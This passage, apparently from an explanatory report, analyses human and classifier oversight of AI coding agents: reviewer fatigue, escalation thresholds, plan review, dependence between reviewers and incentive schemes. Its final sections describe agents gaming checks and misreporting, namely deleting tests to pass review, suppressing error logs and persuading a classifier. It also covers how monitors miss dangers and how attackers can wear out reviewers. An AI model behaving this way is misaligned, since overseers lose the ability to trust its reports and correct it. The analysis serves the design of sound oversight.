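The cost is high because the employer mostly pays for verdicts that would have been right anyway. In the example above, paying $417 for every correct verdict would cost about $416,000 per 1,000 actions, nearly all of it for harmless actions that the reviewer could have approved without reading them. Paying $417 only for each danger stopped would cost about $540 on average. The theorem does not cover this scheme, because the payment depends on whether the AI made an error as well as whether the final verdict was right.

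Under the cheaper scheme, with a base rate of one in 500, a reviewer might answer hundreds of prompts without earning anything, and many people would value a small chance of $417 at less than its expected value. The employer would also have to penalise false alarms, because otherwise the reviewer could collect every bonus by rejecting everything.

Even without a bonus, people may check carefully out of professional pride or fear of causing a disaster. The model leaves out these motives, so it probably overstates how much money is needed. Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better* reports Cachon's advice to make inspection quicker and easier, which lowers the right-hand side of the inequality without requiring a bonus.

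The assumption that reviewers know p is also doubtful. In Qi and Wang's model (*The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, 2026), workers who overestimate an AI's capability reduce their effort too much, and over some range a more capable AI makes the combined performance worse. A reviewer who rarely checks also has little chance to discover that they have overestimated the AI. But neither a correct belief nor a willingness to work guarantees good checking. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) shows that a person who knows they are more accurate than the AI may still accept its answer if the improvement is not worth the work.

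### Planting dangers to keep reviewers alert

Yin and colleagues propose that the employer plant errors and pay a bonus for each one the reviewer corrects. The incentive then depends on how often the employer plants errors, which does not fall as the AI improves. In the earlier example, planting a dangerous command in 5% of prompts would reduce the necessary bonus from $417 to about $17. The average cost would still be about $540 per 1,000 prompts, but the reviewer would earn the bonus dozens of times instead of once or twice. Their experiments simulated rational people, so the results do not show that real reviewers would behave this way.

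Research on visual search gives a second reason to expect planted cases to help. Most other remedies for the low-prevalence effect have failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several that failed, including a forced delay before answering and an eye tracker that told people which parts of the display they had not examined. A countdown on the approve button might therefore achieve little.

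Another remedy was to ask people which item looked most like the target instead of whether a target was present. This eliminated the effect, but it returned when people then had to decide whether the chosen item was a target. Asking a reviewer to pick the riskiest command in a batch could have the same problem, since someone still has to approve or reject that command.

Becker and colleagues had more success with planted targets. In their first experiment, 102 students did 250 ordinary searches in which 10% of the displays contained a target. Adding 50 searches that contained a known target, followed by feedback, improved detection in the ordinary searches, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. An earlier study by Wolfe's group also found that bursts of frequent targets helped, but *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that false alarms rose in that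 study.

The benefit of planting targets was narrow. In later experiments, Becker and colleagues found that it depended on how closely the planted targets matched the real ones, and that it seemed to come from making targets appear more common. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each image.

Besides planting dangerous cases, a designer can raise the base rate by removing harmless actions from the queue. If a guard showed the reviewer 20 of the 1,000 actions, including both dangerous ones, the base rate would rise from 0.2% to 10%. If d′ stayed at 2, the ideal reviewer would catch 97% of the dangers instead of 44%, and would stop about 8 harmless actions instead of 16. In practice d′ would probably fall, because the remaining harmless actions would be the most suspicious-looking ones. The reviewer would also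 never see any danger the guard missed.

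## How many decisions should be sent to a human reviewer?

Every approval prompt uses some of the reviewer's attention, so the rules that decide what to escalate also affect how well the reviewer checks it. Escalation means sending an action to a person instead of letting it run automatically, and the escalation rate is the share of actions escalated. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) treats the reviewer's load as the number of items multiplied by the time each one needs, and compares it with the time available. Two hundred commands at 30 seconds each take 100 minutes. A developer with 20 minutes can give each command six seconds, or read 40 properly and skip the rest.

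Many products take up a lot of the reviewer's time. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found that 15 of 21 agent products ask for approval while the agent works. A single request to restructure a program's login code can trigger dozens of approval prompts.

### A simulated reviewer who tires

Turan modelled what happens when the guard's own escalations wear the reviewer out. The chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action is

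**r(l) = max(r_min, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, l − C))**

where l is the number of reviews so far, C is the reviewer's capacity, and r_min is the minimum reliability, set at 0.2. With a capacity of 25, reliability starts to fall after the 25th review and reaches the minimum at the 65th.

Turan ran the model on 125 labelled coding-agent actions. The guard gave each action a risk score and escalated those at or above a threshold. A dangerous action could get through because the guard let it run or because the tired reviewer approved it. Lowering the threshold makes the first failure rarer and the second more common, so Turan looked for the threshold that let the least danger through:

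| Capacity C | Best escalation rate | Danger let through at the best rate | Danger let through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In every row, showing the reviewer all the actions was worse than showing about two-thirds of them. If the reviewer never tired, it would be better to escalate almost everything under the same guard and Turan's penalties, because the guard cannot reliably distinguish the safe actions here from the unsafe ones.

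The table does not show that real reviewers behave this way. Turan assumed the fatigue curve and acknowledges that the result follows from it. No person reviewed any actions in the simulation, and a language model played the three "reviewers" whose agreement Turan measured. The simulated reviewer also starts out perfect, while Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session.

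An escalation rate of 64% is also not a sensible target for an ordinary coding session. Turan counted 83 of the 125 actions as dangerous, so a guard that escalated much less than two-thirds of them would have had to let some dangerous actions run. In a session where two actions in a thousand are dangerous, the best rate could be far lower.

### When does an extra prompt do harm?

The expected number of dangers caught is

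**dangers caught = dangerous actions escalated × average reliability**

A longer queue usually contains more dangerous actions, but the reviewer tires and becomes less reliable on average. Escalating more decisions therefore leads the reviewer to catch fewer dangerous actions only if average reliability falls by a larger factor than the number of dangerous actions in the queue rises.

Escalating more actions cannot do harm if the guard chooses them at random. Every action in the queue then has the same chance p of being dangerous, so the expected number of dangerous actions caught in n reviews is p × (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ), where rᵢ is the reviewer's reliability on the i-th action. One more review adds p × rₙ₊₁, which shrinks as the reviewer tires but is never negative. More escalation can do harm only when the guard is better than chance, because the extra actions are then safer, on average,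 than those already in the queue.

Anthropic's measurements allow a rough example. Suppose an agent proposes 200 actions, 4 of which are dangerous, and the 20 that the guard ranks as riskiest include 3 of the 4. Anthropic reported early and late detection rates but not the rates in between, so the calculation below assumes that the rate falls linearly from 0.17 at the first prompt to 0.05 after 50 prompts, then stays at 0.05. It also assumes that the dangerous actions are randomly placed within each group.

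| What people review | Prompts | Expected dangers caught, out of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| The guard's top 20 | 20 | 3 × 0.147 = 0.44 |
| Everything, in order of arrival | 200 | 4 × 0.065 = 0.26 |
| Everything, riskiest first | 200 | 3 × 0.147 + 1 × 0.056 = 0.50 |
| Everything, divided among ten fresh reviewers | 200 | 4 × 0.147 = 0.59 |

Sending all 200 actions in order of arrival puts a third more dangers in the queue but cuts the reviewer's average reliability by more than half. The conclusion does not depend on detection declining in a straight line. If detection stayed at 17% for the first 50 prompts and then dropped suddenly, the reviewer would catch an average of 0.51 dangers in the top 20 and 0.32 in the full queue.

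The reviewer catches more with the shorter queue only if the guard's top 20 contain at least 1.8 of the 4 dangers on average. A guard that chose at random would include 0.4 on average, and the reviewer would catch 0.06, less than a quarter of what they would catch by reviewing everything.

The third row shows that the order of the queue matters as well as its length. If the reviewer sees the riskiest actions first, the other 180 cannot affect how those are judged. A person grading finished answers can work in this order, but a coding agent usually must wait for a verdict on one command before proposing the next. Order probably affected Turan's figures too. If the dangerous actions had been spread evenly through the queue, the reviewer would, according to the formula, have let through 61%, 52% and 36% of them at full escalation, 3 to 8 percentage points less than Turan reports.

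Even in the best row, more than three of the four dangerous actions run. Choosing the right number of prompts helps, but it cannot make up for a reviewer who misses most dangerous actions even when fresh. The last row also assumes that each of the ten people starts with a 17% catch rate, and Anthropic's data cannot show whether one person would return to that rate after a break.

### The price of a prompt

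The same numbers give a rule for single actions. On the straight line, each prompt lowers the chance of catching a later danger by 0.0024, as long as that danger arrives within the first 50 prompts. If two dangerous actions are still to come in that period, one more prompt now costs 0.0048 of a danger. The prompt itself catches p × 0.15, if the reviewer's current reliability is 0.15. It is therefore worth sending only if

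**p > 0.0048 / 0.15 ≈ 3.2%**

An action with a 1% chance of being dangerous should run without a prompt, even if the interruption does no harm. In practice, interruptions do some harm. With Turan's 50-to-1 penalties, reviewing the top 20 actions prevents about 22 units of harm and adds 17. Reviewing the other 180 afterwards prevents less than 3 units and adds 179. A miss would have to be about 3,200 times as bad as an unnecessary prompt to justify reviewing those 180. Losing a company's main database could quite possibly be that bad, so it makes little sense to use a single escalation threshold for every kind of action.

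All of this assumes that an extra prompt affects only the reviews after it. But a developer who expects 200 prompts may skim from the start, or stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that automatic approval played a part in 80 of 290 reports of agent problems. Some users had turned it on to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. If long queues lead people to stop reviewing, adding even randomly chosen actions to the queue can reduce the number of dangerous ones caught. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also mentions the threat of attackers deliberately tiring a reviewer.

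### Fewer prompts in an experiment with people

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested shorter queues on people without software backgrounds. Participants supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group of 34 people decided on all 18 actions. A second group of 44 saw only the 10 actions that a language model had escalated, including all 7 that the user had not asked for.

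The group with fewer prompts blocked 53.9% of the unrequested actions, and the group that saw everything blocked 59.6%. These results are not evidence that a shorter queue helps, but they are also only weak evidence against the fatigue models. If reliability follows the straight line used above, cutting 18 prompts to 10 would raise its average by only about 6%, which is too little for an experiment of this size to detect. A fair test would need sessions of at least 50 prompts.

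People with fewer prompts spent longer on each one, about 12 seconds compared with 8. They may have had more attention to give each prompt, or the model may have escalated the actions that took more thought.

A third group of 35 wrote their own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They received about 11 prompts each, nearly as few as the second group, but blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the people who saw everything. Rules that allowed actions automatically explain little of this, because participants had personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that ran. Yan's design cannot establish why this group blocked less, but it does show that two protocols with similar numbers of prompts can protect people to very different degrees.

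A comparison cited in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives some direct support for targeted escalation, which detected about 15% more covert misbehaviour than blanket review at the same false-alarm rate. This is only one comparison, at one setting.

### Deferring to experts with limits

Researchers studied a similar allocation problem before coding agents made it urgent. In "learning to defer", a system learns which cases to decide itself and which to pass to a human expert. Most early methods assumed that the expert was always equally accurate and always available.

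*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) removes the second assumption. Its method, DeCCaF, gives each expert a fixed number of cases per batch. It estimates how likely each expert is to be right about each case, then searches for the best assignment of the whole batch within those limits. Without the limits, the system might send everything to the best expert.

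DeCCaF was tested on applications for bank accounts, some of them fraudulent, with teams of nine simulated analysts. It reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average and clearly beat the earlier methods in five of six scenarios, but in the sixth it did no better than assigning cases at random. DeCCaF assumes that an analyst is as accurate on the last permitted case as on the first, so it can respect a limit on each analyst's caseload but can't help decide what that limit should be.

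*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) presents FALCON, a method that accounts for changes in the expert's accuracy by tracking how many cases the expert has handled. The expert's simulated accuracy rises briefly during a warm-up and then falls along an S-shaped curve. FALCON learns by trial and error which cases are worth the fatigue they will cause, within set limits on the share of cases the expert receives.

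It beat four other methods on all four sets of images, which included photographs and slides of colon tissue. On one set of photographs, Zhang and colleagues also varied how quickly the expert tired. The scores below are average accuracy, in percent, across different ways of dividing the work between AI and expert:

| How the expert tired | FALCON | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Hardly at all | 79.6 | 78.8 |
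| At a normal rate | 76.9 | 73.1 |
| Rapidly | 72.4 | 67.4 |

The benefit of tracking fatigue grew from less than one point to five as the expert tired faster, as one would expect if the method works, but the experts were again simulated. Zhang and colleagues compared their curve with a 1997 study of radiologists, whose detection rate fell from 78% to 66% over 100 mammograms. They then applied that decline to simulated experts reading the colon slides, and FALCON still did best. This made the rate of fatigue more realistic, but the errors were still random and unrelated to how hard each image was.

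Approving commands also differs from classifying images. In these tests the expert's answer replaced the AI's, so a good expert could improve the result in many cases. When an agent is nearly always right, most reviews change nothing, and how well the guard ranks commands matters more.

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how much the ranking of cases matters. The researchers looked for the policy that required the least human review to bring an AI system's audits of patient records up to a set accuracy. Two systems were almost equally accurate without review, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To reach 76%, the first needed human review of 39.2% of its cases and the second 29.6%. The policy chose cases by the system's stated confidence, so a system whose confidence better indicates its errors can need fewer reviews. Average accuracy alone therefore does not determine how many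 cases need review.

### Approving plans instead of actions

A protocol can also save attention by grouping decisions into larger units. For example, a user can approve one plan instead of the 200 commands it describes. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans and 3% of single permission requests, which might suggest that people review plans far more carefully.

Plan size alone could explain the gap. Suppose users object to each action with probability 3%, independently of the others, and reject a plan if they object to any action in it. They would then reject about 39% of plans covering 16 actions (1 − 0.97¹⁶). Real objections are not independent, and plans rarely list every command, but the example shows that users could read plans and individual actions equally carefully and still reject them at such different rates.

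Rejection also means something different for a plan. *WAYPOINT* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) describes developers sending plans back to correct an assumption, add a requirement or change how the agent will build something. Most of these plans would have done no harm. The people who ask for a plan may also already be more careful, or have harder tasks. In another system, where engineers must approve a plan before coding starts, they approved 82% of plans.

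Felder and colleagues also interviewed ten software practitioners, and six said they skimmed plans, limited their time on them or let them through. Five had accepted plans they did not fully understand, often because they expected to inspect the code later. One spent less than five minutes on a plan but read the resulting code line by line. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), a study of 248 people using AI agents for everyday tasks, users readily misplaced their trust in plans that only seemed plausible.

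Reviewing a whole plan can reveal dangers that are not visible when approving one step at a time. In Turan's *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), an agent reads a secret, writes it to a public file and then publishes the file. A reviewer who saw each step alone might reasonably approve all three. But a reviewer who sees only a plan to "clean up old records" cannot tell which database the command will name. The agent may also depart from the plan, and Felder and colleagues note that coding agents frequently do.

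Better plan displays do not necessarily save time. Felder and colleagues built one that lets developers question individual assumptions, and compared it with the standard plan modes of Claude Code and Codex. The 16 developers in the test felt more in control and commented more on what the software should do, but took longer. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a display that listed an agent's assumptions and the task's requirements. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate.

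A protocol could use both levels by asking the user to approve the plan and then escalating only irreversible actions and departures from the plan. To test whether this catches more dangers than approving every command, a developer would need to plant the same danger in plans and in single commands and count how often reviewers stop it. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends planting such errors and recording how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal.

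## How much protection does a second reviewer add?

Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of dangerous actions, and an action runs only if both approve it. If their misses are independent, meaning that the second reviewer is as likely to catch an action the first one missed as any other, together they miss 1% (0.1 × 0.1). Dependence is the degree to which one failure makes a second more likely, and any dependence between the reviewers raises their combined miss rate above 1%. In their 1980 draft for the NRC, Swain and Guttmann called independence between a worker and the person who checks the work "most unusual".

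### Five levels of dependence

THERP offers the analyst five levels of dependence. Each has an equation for the probability that the second person fails after the first has failed, where k is the second person's error probability without any dependence. If both reviewers miss 10% of dangers, the equations give:

| Level | Second reviewer's miss probability after a first miss | Value for k = 0.1 | Chance that both miss |
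|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 0.1 | 1% |
| Low | (1 + 19k) / 20 | 0.145 | 1.45% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k) / 7 | 0.229 | 2.3% |
| High | (1 + k) / 2 | 0.55 | 5.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 10% |

With high dependence, the second reviewer removes a little under half of the misses, instead of the nine-tenths an independent reviewer would remove. When reviewers are very reliable, even low dependence makes shared errors much more common. Two people who each err once in 1,000 cases would both err once in a million if they were independent, but about once in 20,000 with low dependence.

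Swain and Guttmann give no firm rules for choosing a level of dependence. They say dependence increases when two tasks are close together in time or space, and when the people have similar training and status. An analyst who is unsure should pick the higher level.

The numbers in the equations are based on little evidence. Swain and Guttmann called them "interim values" and chose them to give believable answers. They had earlier set low dependence about a quarter of the way from zero to complete dependence, but dropped that value because two tasks that each fail 1% of the time would then fail together 25 times as often as independent ones, which seemed too large an increase.

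### Replacing the levels with a measurement

Analysts have used the equations unchanged for more than 40 years, according to Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*. They combine all five into one formula:

**chance of a second miss after a first = a + (1 − a) × k**

Here a is the degree of dependence, from 0 to 1. Values of 1/20, 1/7 and 1/2 give THERP's low, moderate and high levels. The formula implies that the second reviewer catches a share (1 − a) × (1 − k) of the dangers the first one missed. If a is 0.6, the second reviewer's catch rate for those dangers is 60% lower than usual.

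Yang and Park estimated a from records of student operators who raised a simulated reactor's power from 2% to 50%. For pairs of actions, they compared how often a student failed both with how often a student failed the first. Their estimates for the eight pairs they list range from 20% to 100%, but each rests on only one or two joint failures in 12 to 16 runs. In one of the pairs with a 100% estimate, only one student failed the first action, and that student also failed the second. That result is compatible with almost any degree of dependence.

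The estimates also depend on k. Yang and Park set it at 0.001, SPAR-H's nominal value for an action, rather than using the students' own error rates, which they argue would already include the effects of earlier mistakes. But a third of the students failed one of the actions, so that action may have been difficult even without an earlier mistake. Using that observed rate as k reduces one estimate from 53% to 30%. The formula is more useful for AI oversight than the estimates are, because Yang and Park describe the work as preliminary and it concerns two actions by the same person, whereas a second reviewer is a different person judging the same thing.

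### A person and a classifier judging the same commands

Anthropic's experiment with paid testers provides far more cases. The classifier judged the same dangerous commands as the 1,053 testers, and Anthropic reports that 800 were blocked only by the classifier and 6 only by the tester. Those figures and the two totals determine the rest of the table:

| | Tester rejected | Tester approved | Total |
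|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers missed 110 of the classifier's 116 misses, or 94.8%, compared with 86.4% of all the commands. Anthropic did not calculate a degree of dependence, but Yang and Park's formula gives one:

**a = (0.948 − 0.864) / (1 − 0.864) ≈ 0.62**

This estimate is above THERP's level for high dependence. It is based on the six commands that only testers caught, so chance alone gives it a 95% range of roughly 20% to 85%. Some dependence is likely, because independent testers would have caught about 16 of the 116. The range would be wider if many testers saw the same few commands, since one difficult command could then account for most of the classifier's misses. Anthropic does not report how many different commands it used.

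The calculation uses the testers' overall miss rate as k, although THERP defines k as the rate without any dependence, which nobody measured. Using 85.4%, the testers' miss rate on the commands the classifier caught, would raise the estimate only slightly, to 65%.

Adding the tester to the classifier raises the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. The gain is small partly because the tester tends to miss the same commands as the classifier, but even independent testers with the same miss rate would have raised the share to only 90.5%. If 2 in 1,000 actions are dangerous, a person as inattentive as the tester would have to answer about 88,000 prompts to stop one dangerous action that the classifier had missed.

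Dependence would matter much more for a careful reviewer. Someone who missed only 10% of dangers would raise the share stopped to 98.9% if their misses were independent of the classifier's, but only to 92.8% if a were still 0.62. A careful reviewer's misses might be less dependent on the classifier's, though, because a developer who knows the project may recognise dangers that the classifier cannot.

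The result also changes if the person goes first. The classifier missed 12.1% of the commands that the testers missed, barely above its overall miss rate of 11.0%, so a is only about 1% in that direction. Adding the classifier to the tester raised the share of commands stopped from 13.6% to 89.6%. A likely explanation is that the classifier missed mostly hard commands, while the testers approved all sorts of commands without reading them properly. Describing this pair simply as "highly dependent" would therefore be misleading.

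### Why would two reviewers miss the same danger?

The testers did not see the classifier's verdicts, so they could not have copied them. Tiredness probably doesn't explain the overlap either, because the testers got worse during long sessions while the classifier's block rate stayed flat. Some commands were probably harder for both to recognise as dangerous.

In an ordinary approval protocol, reviewers also often rely on the same information. Swain and Guttmann give the example of a customer who hands a tax firm wrong but believable expense records. The firm cannot detect the error, however good its arithmetic. Two people who approve an agent's work from the same summary are in a similar position. If the summary wrongly describes a live database as a test copy, a second careful reading will not reveal the mistake.

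Shared equipment can have the same effect. In another of Swain and Guttmann's examples, a technician sets up test equipment wrongly 1% of the time and then uses it to calibrate three devices. If each calibration had an independent 1% chance of error, all three would be wrong one time in a million. With the shared setup, Swain and Guttmann estimate one time in a thousand, and even that assumes nine in ten technicians would become suspicious when the second device also seemed to need adjusting. Two reviewers who run the same faulty test on an agent's code also share an error, and if the test passes, the result gives them no reason to suspect it.

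A second reviewer may also know that a colleague has already approved the action. Whaley and colleagues attribute dependence between failures to a wrong picture of the situation that persists from one failure to the next, and explain that new information can correct it. An "approved" label reinforces the wrong picture, because it gives the second reviewer a reason to expect nothing wrong.

Under SPAR-H, when people check work over an operator's shoulder, the second checker has at least moderate dependence and the third at least high. If three such checkers each missed 10% of errors when working alone, then at these minimum levels all three would miss 0.1 × 0.229 × 0.55, or about 1.3%, instead of the 0.1% expected if their misses were independent. The rule does not cover people who check separately, and Whaley and colleagues let analysts choose a lower level if they can justify it.

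The NRC's newer method asks how the first failure changes the conditions for the second. Kichline, Xing and Chang (2021), in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System Dependency Analysis Guidance (IDHEAS-DEP)*, distinguish failures that share a mental model or procedure, failures that compete for limited staff or equipment, and failures that leave the next person with less time or a harder task. In the quick version of the analysis, each cause that applies has its own probability, d, of making the second person fail. With two causes, the result is the same as Yang and Park's formula with

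**a = 1 − (1 − d₁) × (1 − d₂)**

Suppose that a shared summary has a d of 0.3 and a visible first verdict has a d of 0.2. Then a is 0.44, and hiding the verdict reduces it to 0.3. Numbers like these are more useful to a designer than a label such as "moderate", because the designer can see how much each change would lower a. But nobody has measured these values for people reviewing AI.

Replacing the second human reviewer with a program does not guarantee independence either. *Conservative bounds for the pfd*, a paper on software reliability, cites experiments, including one by Knight and Leveson in 1986, in which separately developed versions of a program tended to fail together. Two AI models trained on similar data could plausibly fail together too.

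### Does sharing the job make people check less?

Diffusion of responsibility may lead people to put in less effort when someone else is also responsible, which psychologists call social loafing. This problem is separate from the one THERP's equations describe. It raises each reviewer's own probability of missing a danger, so a second reviewer can add much less protection than expected even if the two rarely miss the same dangers.

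Cymek, Jahn and Manzey tested this in 2016 with 36 people in a simulated chemical plant (*Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*). Participants handled two other tasks while an automated system diagnosed the state of a series of reaction chambers. They could check each diagnosis against the raw data. Half worked alone, and half believed the person at the next workstation was monitoring the same chambers and shared responsibility for them.

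| Who did the checking | Diagnoses fully checked, out of 144 |
|---|---|
| One person working alone | 112 |
| One member of a pair | 85 |
| At least one member of a pair | 125 |

The pairs' advantage over single workers was not statistically significant. It was clearest at the start and shrank as the session went on, because people working alone began to check more and those in pairs slightly less.

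The result was weak because each partner checked less often than people working alone, not because the partners' checks overlapped. If each partner had checked as often as people working alone, and independently of the other, a pair would have covered about 137 diagnoses. At the rate they actually checked, independent partners would have covered about 120, slightly fewer than the pairs did. The experiment was small. It also measured only how often people checked, not how many failures they caught, because the automation never failed.

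A later experiment, reported in *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, did include automation failures. People who shared the monitoring found 25% fewer of them than people working alone, and each pair together did no better than one person. Participants who expected feedback on their individual performance behaved much like people working alone, and their pairs did do better than one person. This is fairly strong evidence that loafing caused the problem, since making each person's work visible removed it.

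Adding more reviewers could make oversight worse. Cymek and colleagues cite a calculation by Scott Sagan in which each added person reduces everyone's reliability by about 15%. In that calculation, teams of two or three still do better than one person, but larger teams eventually do worse.

The effect may extend to machines. According to Thubron's *Working with robots and AI could lead to human complacency*, *Lean back or lean in?* (2023) found that people tend to put less effort into their work when they believe a teammate, including a robot, has already done most of it. Anthropic's testers were not told that a classifier would judge the same commands, so the result above does not include this effect. A person who knows the classifier has already approved a command might check it even less carefully.

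### Double checks in hospitals

Hospitals commonly require two nurses to check high-risk medicines before giving them. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites a classic comparison that found 2.98 errors per 1,000 medicines with one checker and 2.12 with two. The second check was associated with a 29% lower error rate, far less than the 90% reduction expected from an independent checker who misses 10% of errors. The researchers who ran the comparison doubted that such a small difference mattered clinically.

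These figures cannot show why the benefit was small. A second nurse who independently misses 71% of errors would produce the same result as a much better nurse who tends to miss the same errors as the first. The nurse who misses errors independently needs more time or fewer interruptions, while the one who repeats the first nurse's misses needs to check in a different way.

Later research has not settled the question. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* describes a systematic review that found insufficient evidence that double-checking reduces errors. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses* cites Koyama and colleagues for the stronger conclusion that double-checking, as nurses carry it out, is not effective. The more cautious conclusion is better supported, because most of the comparisons did not define independent checking or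 measure how often nurses did it.

A second nurse's signature does not prove that a real check took place. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* explains that routine checks range from independent verification to "primed" confirmation, in which the second nurse already knows the expected answer. In a simulation described in *Opioid Room of Horrors*, staff completed a median of one of the seven items in a double check. Fewer than half checked the dose, the item checked most often.

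High-hazard industries also have confidence in two-person checks despite a lack of evidence for them, according to Watson and Sides in *Check Mate*.

### Giving the second reviewer something different to check

Swain and Guttmann suggest that someone checking a sum should add the column upwards if they first added it downwards, which they say would reduce the dependence between the two attempts from high to low. Some dependence would remain, because a badly written 3 can look like an 8 from either direction. When reviewing an agent's work, one person might read the commands while another inspects the resulting files, with neither relying on the agent's account of them.

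Anthropic uses a version of this idea by hiding the agent's explanations from its classifier, so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier that a dangerous action is safe. Including the agent's messages and command output made the classifier miss more real cases of agents exceeding their instructions. Removing the user's messages as well produced the fewest misses, but the classifier then blocked actions that users had plainly requested. A reviewer therefore needs some of the same information as the agent, in this case the user's instructions, to judge whether an action is appropriate.

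A separate check looks for hostile instructions in the web pages and files that the agent reads. The classifier does not receive this material, so text that gets past the check cannot directly mislead the classifier. An attacker can still succeed by getting the agent to propose an action that looks harmless.

The effect of a second reviewer also depends on how the verdicts are combined. The classifier has two stages, and the second reviews only the actions that the first has flagged, so it blocks an action only if both stages flag it. In Anthropic's tests, the second stage reduced false alarms on ordinary actions from 8.5% to 0.4%, but increased misses on the real cases from 6.6% to 17%. A second reviewer who can overrule a rejection may be worth having, but will not reduce misses. If either reviewer can stop an action, misses fall and false alarms rise.

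When both reviewers are people, each can record a verdict before seeing the other's. This prevents copying, but each may still make less effort because the other is also checking. They therefore also need individual feedback, which is possible when known dangers are planted in the material they review.

The same planted cases can test the pair as a unit. This takes no more cases than testing one reviewer to the same standard, and it can be done without guessing a.

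## What happens when an AI is trained on a mistaken reviewer's verdicts?

When developers train an AI on a reviewer's verdicts, the miss probability is no longer fixed, because it depends on what the AI does and training shifts the AI towards whatever the reviewer approves.

Suppose that a coding agent has to repair a fault in a program, and a reviewer reads its report and approves or rejects the work. The agent does one of three things:

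| Behaviour | True value | Chance of approval | Share before training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs the fault and reports a minor warning that remains | 10 | 80% | 48% |
| Fails and reports the failure | 0 | 10% | 50% |
| Fails and deletes the test that would reveal the fault | −10 | 96% | 2% |

Deleting the test leaves a spotless report, so the reviewer approves hidden failures slightly more often than real repairs. The developers then train the agent on the attempts that the reviewer approved, and repeat the process. In a simple model, each round multiplies a behaviour's share by its chance of approval and rescales the shares so that they add up to 100%:

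| Rounds | Real repairs | Reported failures | Hidden failures | Approval rate | Miss probability | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48% | 50% | 2% | 45% | 13% | 4.6 |
| 1 | 85% | 11% | 4% | 73% | 34% | 8.0 |
| 10 | 79% | 0% | 21% | 83% | 96% | 5.9 |
| 20 | 39% | 0% | 61% | 90% | 96% | −2.3 |
| 30 | 9% | 0% | 91% | 95% | 96% | −8.2 |

Training helps at first, because it removes the failures the reviewer recognises. Soon, most of the failures left are ones the reviewer approves. After 30 rounds, the reviewer is exactly as careful as at the start but misses 96% of failures instead of 13%. The approval rate rises throughout, so a developer who watched only that number would think the agent was still improving.

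The starting miss probability doesn't predict this. If the reviewer approved 60% of hidden failures instead of 96%, the miss probability would start at 12%, almost the same as before, but training would then eliminate hidden failures because the reviewer would approve real repairs more often. The outcome depends on whether some bad behaviour looks better to the reviewer than the best good behaviour, which an average over all failures doesn't measure.

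*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses a similar process for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common way to train an AI on people's judgements. People compare pairs of answers, a "reward model" learns to predict their choices, and the AI learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The paper traces sycophancy to the human preferences rather than to a faulty reward model, and concludes that training amplifies it. Its mathematics assumes unlimited data and perfect optimisation. Its experiments support the predicted direction of the effect, but its proposed correction is still theoretical.

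### Random noise and false beliefs

RLHF usually treats reviewers as noisy but unbiased. The standard formula, called Boltzmann choice, gives the probability that a reviewer prefers behaviour a to behaviour b:

**P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (G(a) − G(b))))**

G is the true value of each behaviour and β is the reviewer's consistency. If behaviour a is 2 points better than behaviour b, a reviewer with a β of 2 chooses a over b 98% of the time, and one with a β of 0.5 does so 73% of the time. When β is 0, the reviewer chooses at random.

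This kind of noise averages out. The reviewer with a β of 0.5 is wrong in 27% of comparisons, but the majority of 101 independent choices would almost never be wrong. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof that unlimited comparisons of this kind reveal the value of every behaviour, up to a constant added to all of them, which doesn't change which behaviour is best.

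Errors caused by a reviewer's false beliefs don't average out over many choices. Lang and colleagues replace G in the formula with the value the reviewer expects, given what they saw. If the reviewer believes the worse behaviour is 2 points better, the majority of 101 choices will almost always be wrong, and collecting more choices only makes the wrong result look more certain. Adding reviewers doesn't help if they all see the same misleading report, as with the tax firm that received false expense records.

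Lang and colleagues acknowledge that real people don't follow the Boltzmann formula closely, but they consider the formula optimistic and expect the problems in practice to be at least as bad.

### When the reviewer sees only a log

The main example is an agent that installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, a package for running calculations on graphics chips. The reviewer sees only a log. If the agent suppresses error messages, a failed CUDA installation leaves the same log as no attempt.

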